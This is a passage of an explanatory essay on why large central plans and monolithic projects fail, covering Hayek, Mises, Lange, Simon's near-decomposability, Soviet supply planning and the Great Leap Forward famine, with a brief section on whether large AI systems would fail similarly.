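# Why large centralised plans and engineering projects fail, and what that implies for large AI systems

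## What a large central plan is, and the ways it can fail

In a central plan, one authority decides in advance and in detail what many separate units will do. The units can be factories, farms, building contractors or teams of programmers. The term comes mostly from economics, where Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, defined central planning as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". Hayek considered competition a form of planning too, done by many separate people, so he saw the dispute as one over who should do the planning.

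A monolithic project delivers little or nothing of use until nearly all its parts are complete and working together. A rail tunnel is monolithic because trains can't use it until it is dug all the way through. A housing programme mostly isn't, because families can move into the first houses while builders work on the rest. Whether a project is monolithic is separate from whether it is centrally planned. A health ministry can centrally plan a thousand clinics that open one by one, and a man building a boat in his garage has a monolithic project with almost no central plan.

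In *Planned Economies*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021) distinguishes planning a whole economy from planning within one. Firms plan all the time, and states have to plan roads, dams, power grids and schools. Shalizi, who describes himself as a market socialist, thinks planning a whole economy is different because of its scale. In every formal version of the problem he knows, the difficulty grows faster than the number of things to plan, so a method that works well for one firm may fail for a country.

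### Three senses of failure

People use the word "failure" for at least three things. A plan can miss its own targets by finishing late, going over budget or producing less than promised. It can do worse than an available alternative. It can also harm people.

A plan can easily fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. Suppose a town builds a bridge. If it opens two years late but is still better than every other way across the river, building it was the right choice even though the plan missed its targets. If a ferry would have carried the same traffic at a tenth of the cost, the bridge was a mistake even if it opened on time. And if the town finishes the bridge on time and at a good price, but clears a neighbourhood to build it and leaves the residents homeless, the plan has succeeded by the planners' own measures despite the harm to those residents.

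A central plan can fail because its objective is bad. Shalizi points out that a firm in a money economy is given its objective, profit, whereas the planners of a whole economy must come up with one, which he calls a hard political problem. A planner who pursues a bad objective efficiently may do more harm than one who pursues it incompetently.

### Five failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct chain of causes that leads a plan or system to fail. The five below often occur together, but distinguishing them matters because fixing one may not fix another.

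The centre may lack local knowledge, the often unwritten facts about particular circumstances that people on the spot know. Hayek's examples include the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers and the estate agent who knows little except temporary opportunities. Similarly, a café's head office may know how many sandwiches it sells without knowing, as the woman at the counter does, that a school party is coming on Thursday. Hayek argues that better data would not be enough, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

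Even with every fact in hand, the calculation may be too large. A host who knows everything about ten guests can still seat them in ten chairs in 3.6 million ways, and with twenty guests the number is about 2.4 billion billion. Good methods avoid trying every arrangement, but they have limits of their own. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, looked at linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan when all the costs and limits are straight-line relationships. For the fastest methods he knew of, the guaranteed bound on the work grew roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so that a problem a thousand times larger could take about 30 billion times as long. (That is an upper bound for an arbitrary problem; one with a helpful structure can be easier.)

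C4SS, an anarchist think tank, notes that people often conflate problems of knowledge with problems of calculation. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) separate the two by asking where the information is and where the computation happens. In an election, the information is spread among millions of voters, but the votes are easy to count centrally. Finding the right move in a hard chess problem is difficult even though all the relevant information is on the board.

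The people who report to the centre and carry out its plan may have different interests from the planners. An office worker who expects her estimate to become her deadline will ask for three weeks to do two weeks' work, and so will everyone else whose estimates go into the schedule. Honest mistakes are less of a problem, since Shalizi notes that planners can allow for unbiased errors and still do well on average. But people also lie to planners about what they have and what they can do, and he writes that there is "no good mathematical way" around this.

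The parts may be tightly coupled. Coupling is the degree to which a change or fault in one part forces changes in others. An interview published by the Rotman School of Management uses the example of Thanksgiving dinner, where the date cannot move and there is only one turkey, so an oven that breaks at noon ruins the day. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) treats coupling as one dimension of risk and the complexity of the interactions between parts as another. The book opens with a bad morning, summarised on Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* page, in which the coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked in the house, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but in combination they make somebody miss an interview.

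Bad news may not reach the people who could change course. Sometimes a person hides it, like a builder who keeps promising a kitchen by Christmas to put off the client's anger. In other cases nobody knows about the problem yet. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing large software projects, observed that delays tend to go unnoticed until the finished pieces are tested together, close to the delivery date. By then the project is fully staffed, so each day of delay costs the most. A plan that started from honest figures can still fail this way if the figures stop being true and the work continues.

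Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much feedback helps in solving a problem. The safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about five hundred. Monolithic projects resemble a safe without clicks, because their builders may have little evidence of whether any part is right until nearly everything is in place.

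### The arithmetic of size

Coordination cost is the time and effort spent keeping the parts of an undertaking consistent with each other. It grows quickly because the number of possible pairs of people rises faster than the number of people, which is the standard explanation and comes from Brooks. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person has n − 1 possible partners and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times as many pairs.

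Large projects usually use a hierarchy to limit the number of communication links. A hundred people can form 4,950 pairs, but if everyone except the head has exactly one boss, there are only n − 1 reporting links, or 99. Brooks thought people also need to communicate outside these reporting lines, which is why organisations add committees and task forces. Communication can involve more than the 4,950 pairs, because some questions need three or four people in the room. New staff also need training, which takes experienced people away from the work, and someone has to divide the tasks again. These problems led to Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he offered as an outrageous oversimplification.

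A project with many steps can fail more often than it succeeds, even when each step is reliable. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and one failure spoils the result. The chance that the project succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If checks catch and correct nine in ten errors, each step fails only once in a thousand times, and the project's chance of success rises to about 90%.

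| People or steps (n) | Possible pairs | Links in a hierarchy | All steps succeed, at 99% each | The same, with checks that catch nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 0.004% | 37% |

On these figures, checking allows a plan to be about ten times as large, since a thousand checked steps do as well as a hundred unchecked ones. The assumptions are optimistic in one respect, because real errors often share a cause. A specification that everybody misreads can spoil fifty steps and get past every check. The assumptions are also too harsh on failed steps, since many projects survive one that someone repairs or works around. Checks are also extra parts. Perrow argues that warnings and safeguards add to a system's complexity and may create new kinds of accident, a risk the last column leaves out.

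### Simon's remedy: near-decomposability

The standard remedy is to build a large thing out of parts that mostly don't affect each other. Simon introduced it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about a thousand pieces. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

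Simon roughly estimated that, with a one in a hundred chance of interruption for each piece added, Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives a ratio nearer two thousand, since Tempus has to place some 2.3 million pieces for every watch he finishes and Hora about 1,170. Either way, Tempus goes out of business. The watches are equally complex, and the whole difference comes from the stable stages in Hora's assembly, which a monolithic project lacks.

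Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak, though not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within any one room are almost equally warm, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

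In the short run, each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behaviour. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Dividing an organisation into departments has a similar effect. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, talk freely within their teams, and leave communication across teams to the ten team leaders, the number of pairs who can talk to each other falls from 4,950 to 495.

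This helps with coupling and the size of the calculation, and leaves many local decisions to people with local knowledge. It does much less about conflicting interests and hidden bad news, because a single reading from each part is useful only if nobody distorts it.

The remedy also requires a problem whose parts are only weakly linked. Simon believed that economies mostly meet this condition, because the price of most goods depends on a few other goods and some broad averages, with household consumption as the big exception. Shalizi is less hopeful, because all production needs scarce labour, so a decision in one industry affects every other, and planners cannot solve each industry separately and add up the answers. The two positions are compatible, since Simon claimed only that most links are weak, and even weak links matter to someone who wants the best plan for the whole economy.

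Designers also don't always use the remedy where they could. Konrad Hinsen writes on his blog that Simon's architecture is uncommon in software and that current tools support it poorly. Brooks describes how links between parts return. In his example, one programmer slows down a routine because users will rarely need it, while a colleague is designing a major component that depends on that routine being fast, and neither can see the conflict from his own work.

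### Two questions about AI

Two questions bear on whether any of this applies to artificial intelligence. Could AI run a central plan that people could not? Would a large AI system fail as large human organisations do?

In the first question, AI is the planner, and it plans for people, firms and machines. Faster computation helps most directly with the size of the calculation. It much less obviously helps with facts nobody has written down, or with people who have reasons to misreport.

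The second question is about AI as the organisation. This could be one very capable system with many internal parts, or many AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. Copies of a single model might have fewer conflicting interests than a human workforce, or pass messages faster. The number of pairs still grows faster than the number of agents or parts, and errors still compound across steps, though the effort each link takes and the error rate of each step can differ. It would be only partly reassuring if such an organisation were prone to the same failures, because a system can miss its own goal and still do a great deal of harm.

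Most of the evidence on both questions comes from past human undertakings, and the famous failures among them are a selected sample. Writers choose them because they failed, and few people want to read about a project that went to plan. Suppose a hundred projects all have tightly coupled parts and ten of them collapse. A reader who hears only about the ten will find tight coupling in every case and may conclude that it dooms a project, even though the other ninety did not collapse. A well-documented failure can show step by step how a mode of failure operates, but estimating how often it occurs requires records that include ordinary projects and successes. Failures can also be missing from the evidence, because an authority that controls the records can keep its own failures out of them.

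## Soviet supply planning

The Soviet Union ran most of its economy by central plan from the late 1920s until shortly before it collapsed in 1991. Each year Gosplan, the state planning committee, worked out how much steel, cement and cloth the country should produce and who should receive it. The plan covered deliveries between factories as well as finished goods, so a tractor works that ran short of steel couldn't simply buy more. The state kept most of its economic records secret, so for decades outsiders saw little beyond the published plans and what happened on the factory floor. Since the 1990s historians have been able to read many internal files from the Stalin years. Some of their findings fit neither side of a debate that economists began in 1920.

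### Prices without markets

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state would have no way to find the cheapest method of making anything. He accepted that consumer goods would still have prices, because citizens could trade them, even for money. If smokers traded one cigar for five cigarettes, for example, that would be a price. But the state would own every machine, mine and railway line, and Mises concluded that these could have no prices because nobody could trade them.

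Mises thought the state would be able to decide what it wanted but would have trouble choosing how to produce it. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But suppose planners are choosing between two routes for a new railway, one of which needs 2,000 more tons of steel while the other needs 300,000 more hours of digging. If steel and labour have prices, the planners can compare the cost of each route. Without prices, they have no common unit for comparing steel with labour and, Mises thought, could only guess.

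Many socialists wanted to use hours of labour as the common unit. Mises responded with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make in total. The first takes eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract. The second takes nine hours of work plus one unit of the same material. Measured in labour hours the two goods are equal, but the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Mises also objected that an hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a porter's have no fixed rate of exchange until a market sets one.

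Mises made two exceptions. A nationalised firm inside a market economy can use the prices around it, and an economy in which nothing ever changes could keep allocating resources as the market did before it.

The best-known socialist reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange. Econlib's short biography, *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, dates it to 1936 and 1937 and describes a system in which the government owns the major industries and a central planning board sets prices. The board doesn't need to know the right prices at the start, and in Lange's original essay it begins with prices "chosen at random", which managers and consumers treat as fixed when they decide what to make and buy. If builders and furniture factories ask for 120,000 planks and the sawmills offer 100,000, the board raises the price of planks, and it lowers the price if planks pile up. It repeats this for every good until supply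 and demand match.

This answers Mises's objection in its own terms, since machines and steel now have prices although nobody owns them privately, but it doesn't settle what incentives the managers would have. In his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the economist Jacek Kochanowicz points out that the state would need many inspectors to check whether each manager had really picked the cheapest method, by comparing his accounts with what he might have done instead.

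Hayek made a different objection in 1945. Economists had shown that if someone has all the data about resources, techniques and wants, logic is enough to find the best use of the resources. Hayek replied that nobody ever has all the data, because they exist only as scattered, partly contradictory pieces of knowledge held by many people. The data also go out of date. He thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that a factory manager spends much of his energy on small adjustments that no yearly plan could contain.

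Hayek uses tin as an example. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. People who use tin then use less of it or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction, though hardly any of them know what happened, because they need to know only the price. Hayek didn't claim that the adjustment was perfect, and he thought prices worked less well the more rigid they were.

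Lange returned to the subject in the 1960s and wrote that computers had made his task much simpler. His opponents had said that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations needed to find all the prices. Lange replied that a computer could do it in under a second, without the booms, slumps and sudden losses that occur when a real market finds prices by trial and error. He conceded that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people bought.

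The computer helps with the size of the calculation, but Hayek's objection was that planners must find out what every factory could do with every mixture of inputs before they can write down the equations. Lange's older scheme copes better with this objection because managers don't have to report what they know and simply respond to prices. But it can be slow to adjust. If the board revises its prices every three months, the tin users carry on as before for up to three months after the mine closes.

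### How Gosplan drew up the yearly plan

Soviet planners worked mainly with quantities. The leadership chose the priorities, Gosplan turned them into provisional targets, and the ministries and factories replied with requests for the materials they would need. Gosplan then tried to reconcile the targets with the requests using material balances. A material balance is a table for one good that lists its sources, such as production, imports and stocks, on one side and every planned use on the other.

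The difficulty is that changing one table changes others. Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. A ton of steel needs 0.5 tons of coal, a ton of coal needs 0.1 tons of steel (for pit props and rails, say), and final users want 100 tons of each. If S and C are the total outputs in tons,

S = 100 + 0.1C
C = 100 + 0.5S

Planners begin with targets of 100 tons of coal and 100 tons of steel. Producing that coal will use 10 tons of steel, and producing that steel will use 50 tons of coal, so they raise the steel target to 110 tons and the coal target to 150. But producing the extra steel takes more coal and producing the extra coal takes more steel, so they have to raise the targets again.

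| Round | Steel target | Coal target | Steel left for users | Coal left for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 115 | 155 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 115.5 | 157.5 | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| Exact answer | 115.8 | 157.9 | 100 | 100 |

If the planners stop after one round, every factory can hit its target and the country will still be short of coal and steel. Making 150 tons of coal uses 15 of the 110 tons of steel, which leaves 95. Making 110 tons of steel uses 55 of the 150 tons of coal, which also leaves 95. Users get five tons less of each than planned.

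Gosplan's staff worked by hand for most of the Soviet period and had a few months to prepare the plan, so they rarely traced the indirect effects of a change very far. One easier way to balance a table was to assume that producers would need less material. In the example, the first-round targets balance if the planners assume that the mines will use a third less steel per ton of coal and the mills 9% less coal per ton of steel. This doesn't change what the mines and mills actually need, so the people waiting for deliveries discover a shortage that was missing from the plan.

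The effect of a shortage also depends on who goes short. Suppose the state gives final users their full 100 tons of steel. The mines then get 10 tons instead of 15, which is enough to dig only 100 tons of coal. If final users also take their full 100 tons of coal, the mills get none and steel production stops. Planners therefore had good reason to supply heavy industry first and let households and low-priority trades absorb the errors. This coupling between industries helps explain why a country that produced plenty of steel could have so few goods in its shops.

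The error shrinks quickly in this example, by a factor of twenty every two rounds. In an economy where about half of all output goes into making other things, it would roughly halve with each round, and getting it under 1% would take seven rounds. With thousands of linked tables, that is a great deal of work for clerks, but even an old computer could do it easily. The shortage left after one round is therefore a real calculation failure that computers can fix.

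Soviet planning tables left out detail that would have been hard to add. Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* cites the economist Alec Nove's count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. Gosplan itself kept about two thousand balances in the later decades. If those had covered everything, each would have stood for about 6,000 products. A balance for steel pipe could be exactly right in tons while an oilfield waited for a diameter that nobody was making.

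### Kantorovich's method and the number of goods

A plan can balance and still be wasteful. C4SS recounts that in 1939, after officials asked him to help plan plywood production, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to search for the best plan among those that balance. His technique is called linear programming, and a small made-up example shows what it can do.

A workshop has two lathes and needs equal numbers of birch and pine sheets. The new lathe cuts 30 birch sheets or 20 pine sheets an hour, and the old one cuts 30 birch or 10 pine. If each lathe cuts equal numbers of both, an eight-hour day yields 156 pairs. If instead the new lathe cuts pine all day and the old one cuts birch for six hours and pine for two, the day yields 180 pairs, 15% more.

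The solution also yields prices. In the best plan the old lathe makes both kinds of sheet, and making one more pine sheet on it means making three fewer birch sheets. If the foreman announces that one pine sheet is worth three birch, the man on the new lathe can work out that an hour of pine is worth 60 birch sheets and an hour of birch only 30. He will correctly choose pine without having seen the plan. Economists call these values shadow prices. They are a serious reply to Mises, because they put a value on pine, birch and machine time although nobody has bought or sold any of them.

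The foreman first had to know how fast each lathe really worked and that the workshop wanted equal numbers. Kantorovich assumed a "given assortment" of this kind, with the proportions already fixed. Shalizi objects that this only moves the problem back a step, since somebody still has to decide how many towels the country wants for each nappy.

In the late 1960s, a group of economists and computer scientists known as the "optimal planners" began pushing for the supply system to use linear programming (Said, 2016, *Optimizing things in the USSR*). They thought computers would at least let planners work in more detail, lumping fewer goods together.

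Shalizi's essay asks how much computing such a plan for the whole economy would need. For a problem with n variables and m constraints, the best guarantee he knew of puts the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error that the planners will accept. When constraints grow in step with variables, the two powers add up to the 3.5 of the earlier bound.

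He then supposes, generously, that a computer can solve a problem with 12 million variables, one for each product, in one second. But a plan that includes transport needs a separate variable for each product in each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a man in Moscow. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and solving the problem takes about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Computer speed would have to double about 35 times to bring that back to one second, or about 70 times if dates and places together multiply the variables by a million.

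Shalizi argues that accepting a less accurate plan hardly helps, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Allowing an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand cuts the work by a third, but the planners need to cut it by a factor of many billions. The optimal planners hoped to compute only the prices and leave the rest to the factories, but by any method Shalizi knew of, that is as hard as computing the whole plan.

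The method also assumes that the ten-thousandth nappy costs at least as much to make as the first. That isn't true of much of the economy. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few people are on it. Nobody has a general method that handles such fixed costs efficiently on a large scale. Markets have trouble with them too, and tend to end up with monopolies.

He does take seriously the option of dividing the economy into pieces that can each ignore most of the others. Each piece would then look much like a firm. He cites work by Rob Axtell in which traders who bargain in pairs come close to an equilibrium in a time that grows only with the square of the number of goods. A thousandfold increase in goods would then multiply the time by a million, far less than 30 billion, although the equilibrium they approach depends on who happens to trade first.

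The argument is strong against trying to find the best plan for every product in every place, though it is still disputed whether modern computers or AI have made such a plan feasible to compute. It is much weaker as an explanation of what went wrong in the Soviet Union, where, as Shalizi himself says, nobody came close to trying this. Keeping the shops stocked also doesn't require the best plan, only a consistent one with some slack, and a consistent plan takes much less computation to find.

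### The network that Glushkov wanted

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network linking the country's factories, regional centres and Moscow. It would have collected data as work went on and helped planners revise the plan. Computing time wasn't what stopped the project. In *Red Plenty*, the Francis Spufford novel that prompted Shalizi's essay, a character recalls a paper showing that Glushkov's scheme would take the best available machine a hundred million years, but that account is fictional.

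The proposed Soviet computer network was defeated by a dispute over who would control it. Whoever ran it could have inspected every ministry's accounts, so agencies competed to run it and ministries were reluctant to be inspected. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the full scheme in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. The leadership approved a reduced version, and the ministries built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

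The network would have spared Gosplan a lot of retyping and perhaps allowed a few more rounds of balancing. But it would also have transmitted whatever figures the factories chose to enter, accurate or not. *Optimizing things in the USSR* reports a researcher's complaint that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on the model.

### What the archives contain

*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, describes the regime as "indifferent to calculation" and preoccupied with punishing and deterring its enemies. The theorists had instead pictured a board of experts who wanted the best for society and dealt directly with factories. In practice, people at every level decided by intuition, precedent and common sense. Formal rules were plentiful, but the people who made them kept revising or overriding them, and the people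 below fell back on custom.

The central staff was probably too small to optimise plans carefully. In the early 1930s the Politburo had about 230 specialists of its own and Gosplan had 900. Stalin meant to settle the large questions and delegate the rest. But officials at every level distrusted their subordinates and knew that a superior could reverse any decision, so they referred even trivial matters upwards. Gregory and Harrison call this the "dictator's curse". Between 1930 and 1941 the state issued almost 4,000 published decrees and more than 28,000 secret ones, or about seven a day. Over 5,000 of the secret decrees were known to only a handful of people, which probably made them harder to carry out.

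Officials could change the yearly plan on any day of the year, so it was more like a queue of requests, with the best-connected at the front, than the plan described in textbooks. Stalin complained in his letters about "paper fulfilment", and he seems to have understood that officials who took over a branch of industry soon began to argue for its interests. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the campaign against "disloyal" managers until Stalin made him minister of heavy industry, after which he defended them. Lazar Kaganovich oversaw transport for the party, then became transport minister and started demanding more rails. Gregory and Harrison found no factions at the top that disagreed about general policy in these years; the quarrels were between departments.

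Better mathematics probably wouldn't have changed much under Stalin, since the archives show that the leaders had little interest in the mathematics available to them. The archives can't rule out that the leaders neglected calculation because it was hopeless, and fell back on precedent as people do when they have too many decisions to make.

Gregory and Harrison conclude that Stalin tried to maximise the surplus, meaning output minus consumption, and watched living standards chiefly because he feared that workers might revolt if consumption fell too low. The planners' goals therefore differed from those in the textbooks, and some of the empty shelves were an intended result. By the leadership's own measure, the plan was partly succeeding even in 1932–33, when millions in Ukraine starved while the state collected their grain.

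### Two bad incentives

When planners base targets on past output, managers have a reason to produce less than they can. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Gosplan usually started from last year's output and added a few per cent. A manager with a plan of 100 tons might run a factory that could make 115. If he makes 115, he gets a bonus this year and a plan of perhaps 118 next year, which he will miss, and he may lose his bonus for years or his job. If he makes 102, he gets a smaller bonus now and a plan of 105 that he can meet comfortably. He therefore makes 102, and he also asks for more steel than he needs in case deliveries fail.

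Tens of thousands of factories did this, so Gosplan's figures for what the economy could produce were all wrong in the same direction, and the errors didn't cancel out. A bigger computer would have used the same figures, so its best plan would still have assumed that factories could make only 102 tons.

The Soviet leadership could have promised to leave targets unchanged for five years, so that a manager who revealed spare capacity would keep the benefit. Officials announced similar reforms more than once, but the leadership could break any such promise. When steel was short and a factory had just shown that it could make 15% more, the leadership faced a strong temptation to raise that factory's target.

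The same inability to keep a commitment causes the soft budget constraint, the Hungarian economist János Kornai's term for a loss-making unit's expectation that it will be rescued. A factory that overspends can't pay its suppliers, who then can't pay theirs. If the state lets the factory close, the plan loses its output, and every factory that depended on that output misses its own target. So the state bank lends the factory more money. The manager learns that he will suffer little for waste, and he asks for even more material, which makes the shortages worse.

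Economists used to disagree about whether the shortages were an accident of this kind or officials created them to collect bribes. Gregory and Harrison found no support in the archives for the bribery theory. They trace the soft budget constraint to Stalin's industrialisation drive, and they think it lasted because he could not commit himself to financial discipline. They were surprised to find that managers cared a good deal about money and pushed constantly for higher prices. Markets of a sort also existed everywhere, though they worked badly and depended heavily on personal ties.

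Soviet leaders knew about these failings for sixty years but couldn't correct them, which is a different problem from never hearing the bad news. The first serious experiment with decentralising reform began in 1932, two decades before historians had thought such ideas were circulating. It was much like the reforms that officials tried after Stalin died in 1953. It ended quickly, as did the reforms that followed.

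### The fast decades and the slow ones

The Soviet economy grew quickly at first. Official figures exaggerated the growth, so economists generally use Western reconstructions, which are also uncertain. The figures below are rounded and are like those collected in Gur Ofer's 1987 survey.

| Period | Approximate growth of national output, per year |
|---|---|
| 1928–1940 | just under 6% |
| 1950s | just under 6% |
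| 1960s | about 5% |
| 1970–1975 | between 3.5% and 4% |
| 1975–1980 | about 2.5% |
| 1980–1985 | about 2% |

The table leaves out the 1940s, which the war dominated. Output can also grow without people living better. Older estimates show almost no rise in consumption per person in the 1930s, while later work suggests an increase of about a quarter.

These figures count against the strongest version of Mises's argument. He expected "the senseless output of an absurd apparatus", but such an apparatus shouldn't grow at nearly 6% a year in two separate periods. He could reply that Soviet planners had foreign prices and factories to copy, which roughly fits his own exception for state firms in a market world. He could also say that rising steel output doesn't prove that anybody needed the steel.

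One possible explanation for the slowdown is that planning became too complex. In 1930 the planners wanted coal, steel and electricity, but by 1980 they had to deal with 12 million products. If complexity were the main cause, the economy's use of its workers and machines should have improved at a steadily slower rate. Economists measure this improvement by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra labour and capital.

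*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet productivity grew at a roughly constant rate from 1950 to 1987, but the return on each additional machine fell. Falling returns can slow an economy by themselves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose capital grows by 8% a year, and labour and productivity each grow by 1%. If each extra 1% of capital adds 0.4% to output and each extra 1% of labour adds 0.6%, output grows by 4.8% a year. Once machines are so plentiful that an extra 1% of capital adds only 0.1% and an extra 1% of labour adds 0.9%, output grows by 2.7% a year, even though productivity still grows by 1%.

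Japan and South Korea also grew by accumulating capital, and Easterly and Fischer found that the Soviet Union relied on it no more than those countries did. In their account, the Soviet Union differed because its industry was bad at replacing workers with machines, so extra machines soon added little to output. Defence spending also did some harm, though they call its contribution modest and the evidence tentative.

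On this accounting, growing complexity directly explains almost none of the slowdown, though it could have contributed indirectly. Planning itself may make it harder to replace workers with machines, for instance if the ministry delivers a new machine and nobody has planned for the spare parts. The same growth figures also fit a different explanation, in which machines replaced workers about as easily as elsewhere and productivity growth fell. Complexity could play a larger part in that explanation, but so, equally, could hidden capacity, soft budgets and the growing difficulty of copying foreign technology as a country catches up.

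Easterly and Fischer also found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, given the country's levels of investment and education. This is strong evidence that something about the system badly hurt growth, and planning is the obvious candidate, but we can infer little from it about which part of planning was to blame. The planners' calculations were crudest in the 1930s, when 900 specialists worked without computers and officials constantly changed the plan, yet growth was then close to its fastest. A government can get a few basic goods with a poor plan if it puts them first and accepts that people will go without other things.

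## China's Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1958 to rapidly industrialise China and reorganise its farming. He wanted to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Within three years the campaign had led to the deadliest famine on record. Soviet factory managers usually hid what they could produce to keep their targets low, but Chinese officials in 1958 mostly lied to make their grain harvests look larger. The state calculated its share from these inflated reports and took it from the actual harvest.

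### From targets to famine

The state already controlled nearly all the country's food. It had made itself the only legal buyer of grain in 1953, and by the late 1950s it had merged private farms into collectives, banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving away. Each autumn it took a quota of grain to feed the cities, trade abroad for machinery and build reserves. Villagers ate what remained in communal kitchens. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, point out that this system made the government the only insurer against a bad harvest, in a country where about 80% of people worked in agriculture.

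Mao announced in November 1957 that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for a slower pace, and in 1958 Mao made them confess that this was a mistake. He also purged cautious provincial leaders and promoted enthusiastic ones. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials then competed to report record harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By September officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tons, and the highest claim for rice, from Guangdong, had reached about 450 tons per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre.

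Provincial governments exaggerated too. Shandong reported four times its real harvest for 1958 and Sichuan twice, while Jilin, which exaggerated least among the 22 provinces with figures, overstated its harvest by 13%. Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, gave a corrected estimate of 425 million tons for the national harvest and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the real figure was about 200 million.

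The false surplus led to decisions that made the real harvest smaller. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed planting less. The area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people left farm work between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Those who stayed no longer earned more by working harder. Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* (2005) attributes the collapse in grain output to a systemic failure of central planning, in which the government sped up industrialisation because it expected collective farms to be far more productive. Bad weather also contributed, and the government later blamed the collapse mainly on it.

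In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the harvest fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959. The state's share rose from 19% to 24%, so it took about 30 million tons, up from 27 million. China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. Village stocks began to run out early in 1960, and the communal kitchens that had served generous meals a year before had nothing to cook. People ate unripe crops from the fields. The old and the very young died in the greatest numbers. Survivors were too weak to work properly and had eaten much of the seed, which reduced the next harvest as well.

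In 1961 the government imported 5.8 million tons of grain, up from 66,000 tons the year before, and released large amounts from its reserves. It had already begun sending industrial workers back to their villages. It now also took less grain from the provinces, and the famine ended.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Meng and colleagues cite estimates of 16.5 million by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by the demographer Judith Banister and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. Fan and colleagues compare official death rates with the average for 1955–57, which gives about 4.1 million extra deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. The total, about 16.3 million, is slightly below Coale's figure. Official rates omit any unregistered deaths, and the totals also depend on how many deaths are counted as normal.

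### Why productive regions suffered more

Meng and colleagues found that after the state had taken its quotas from the 1959 harvest, rural China still had enough grain to give everyone there about 2,330 calories a day. They estimate that the average person, counting children and the elderly, needed 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy growth. The average supply was well above even the higher figure, which matters because 804 calories might not keep people alive for months. Quotas alone would have pushed the average below 804 only if the state had taken 73% of the harvest. Many people therefore starved because the remaining grain was unevenly distributed between places.

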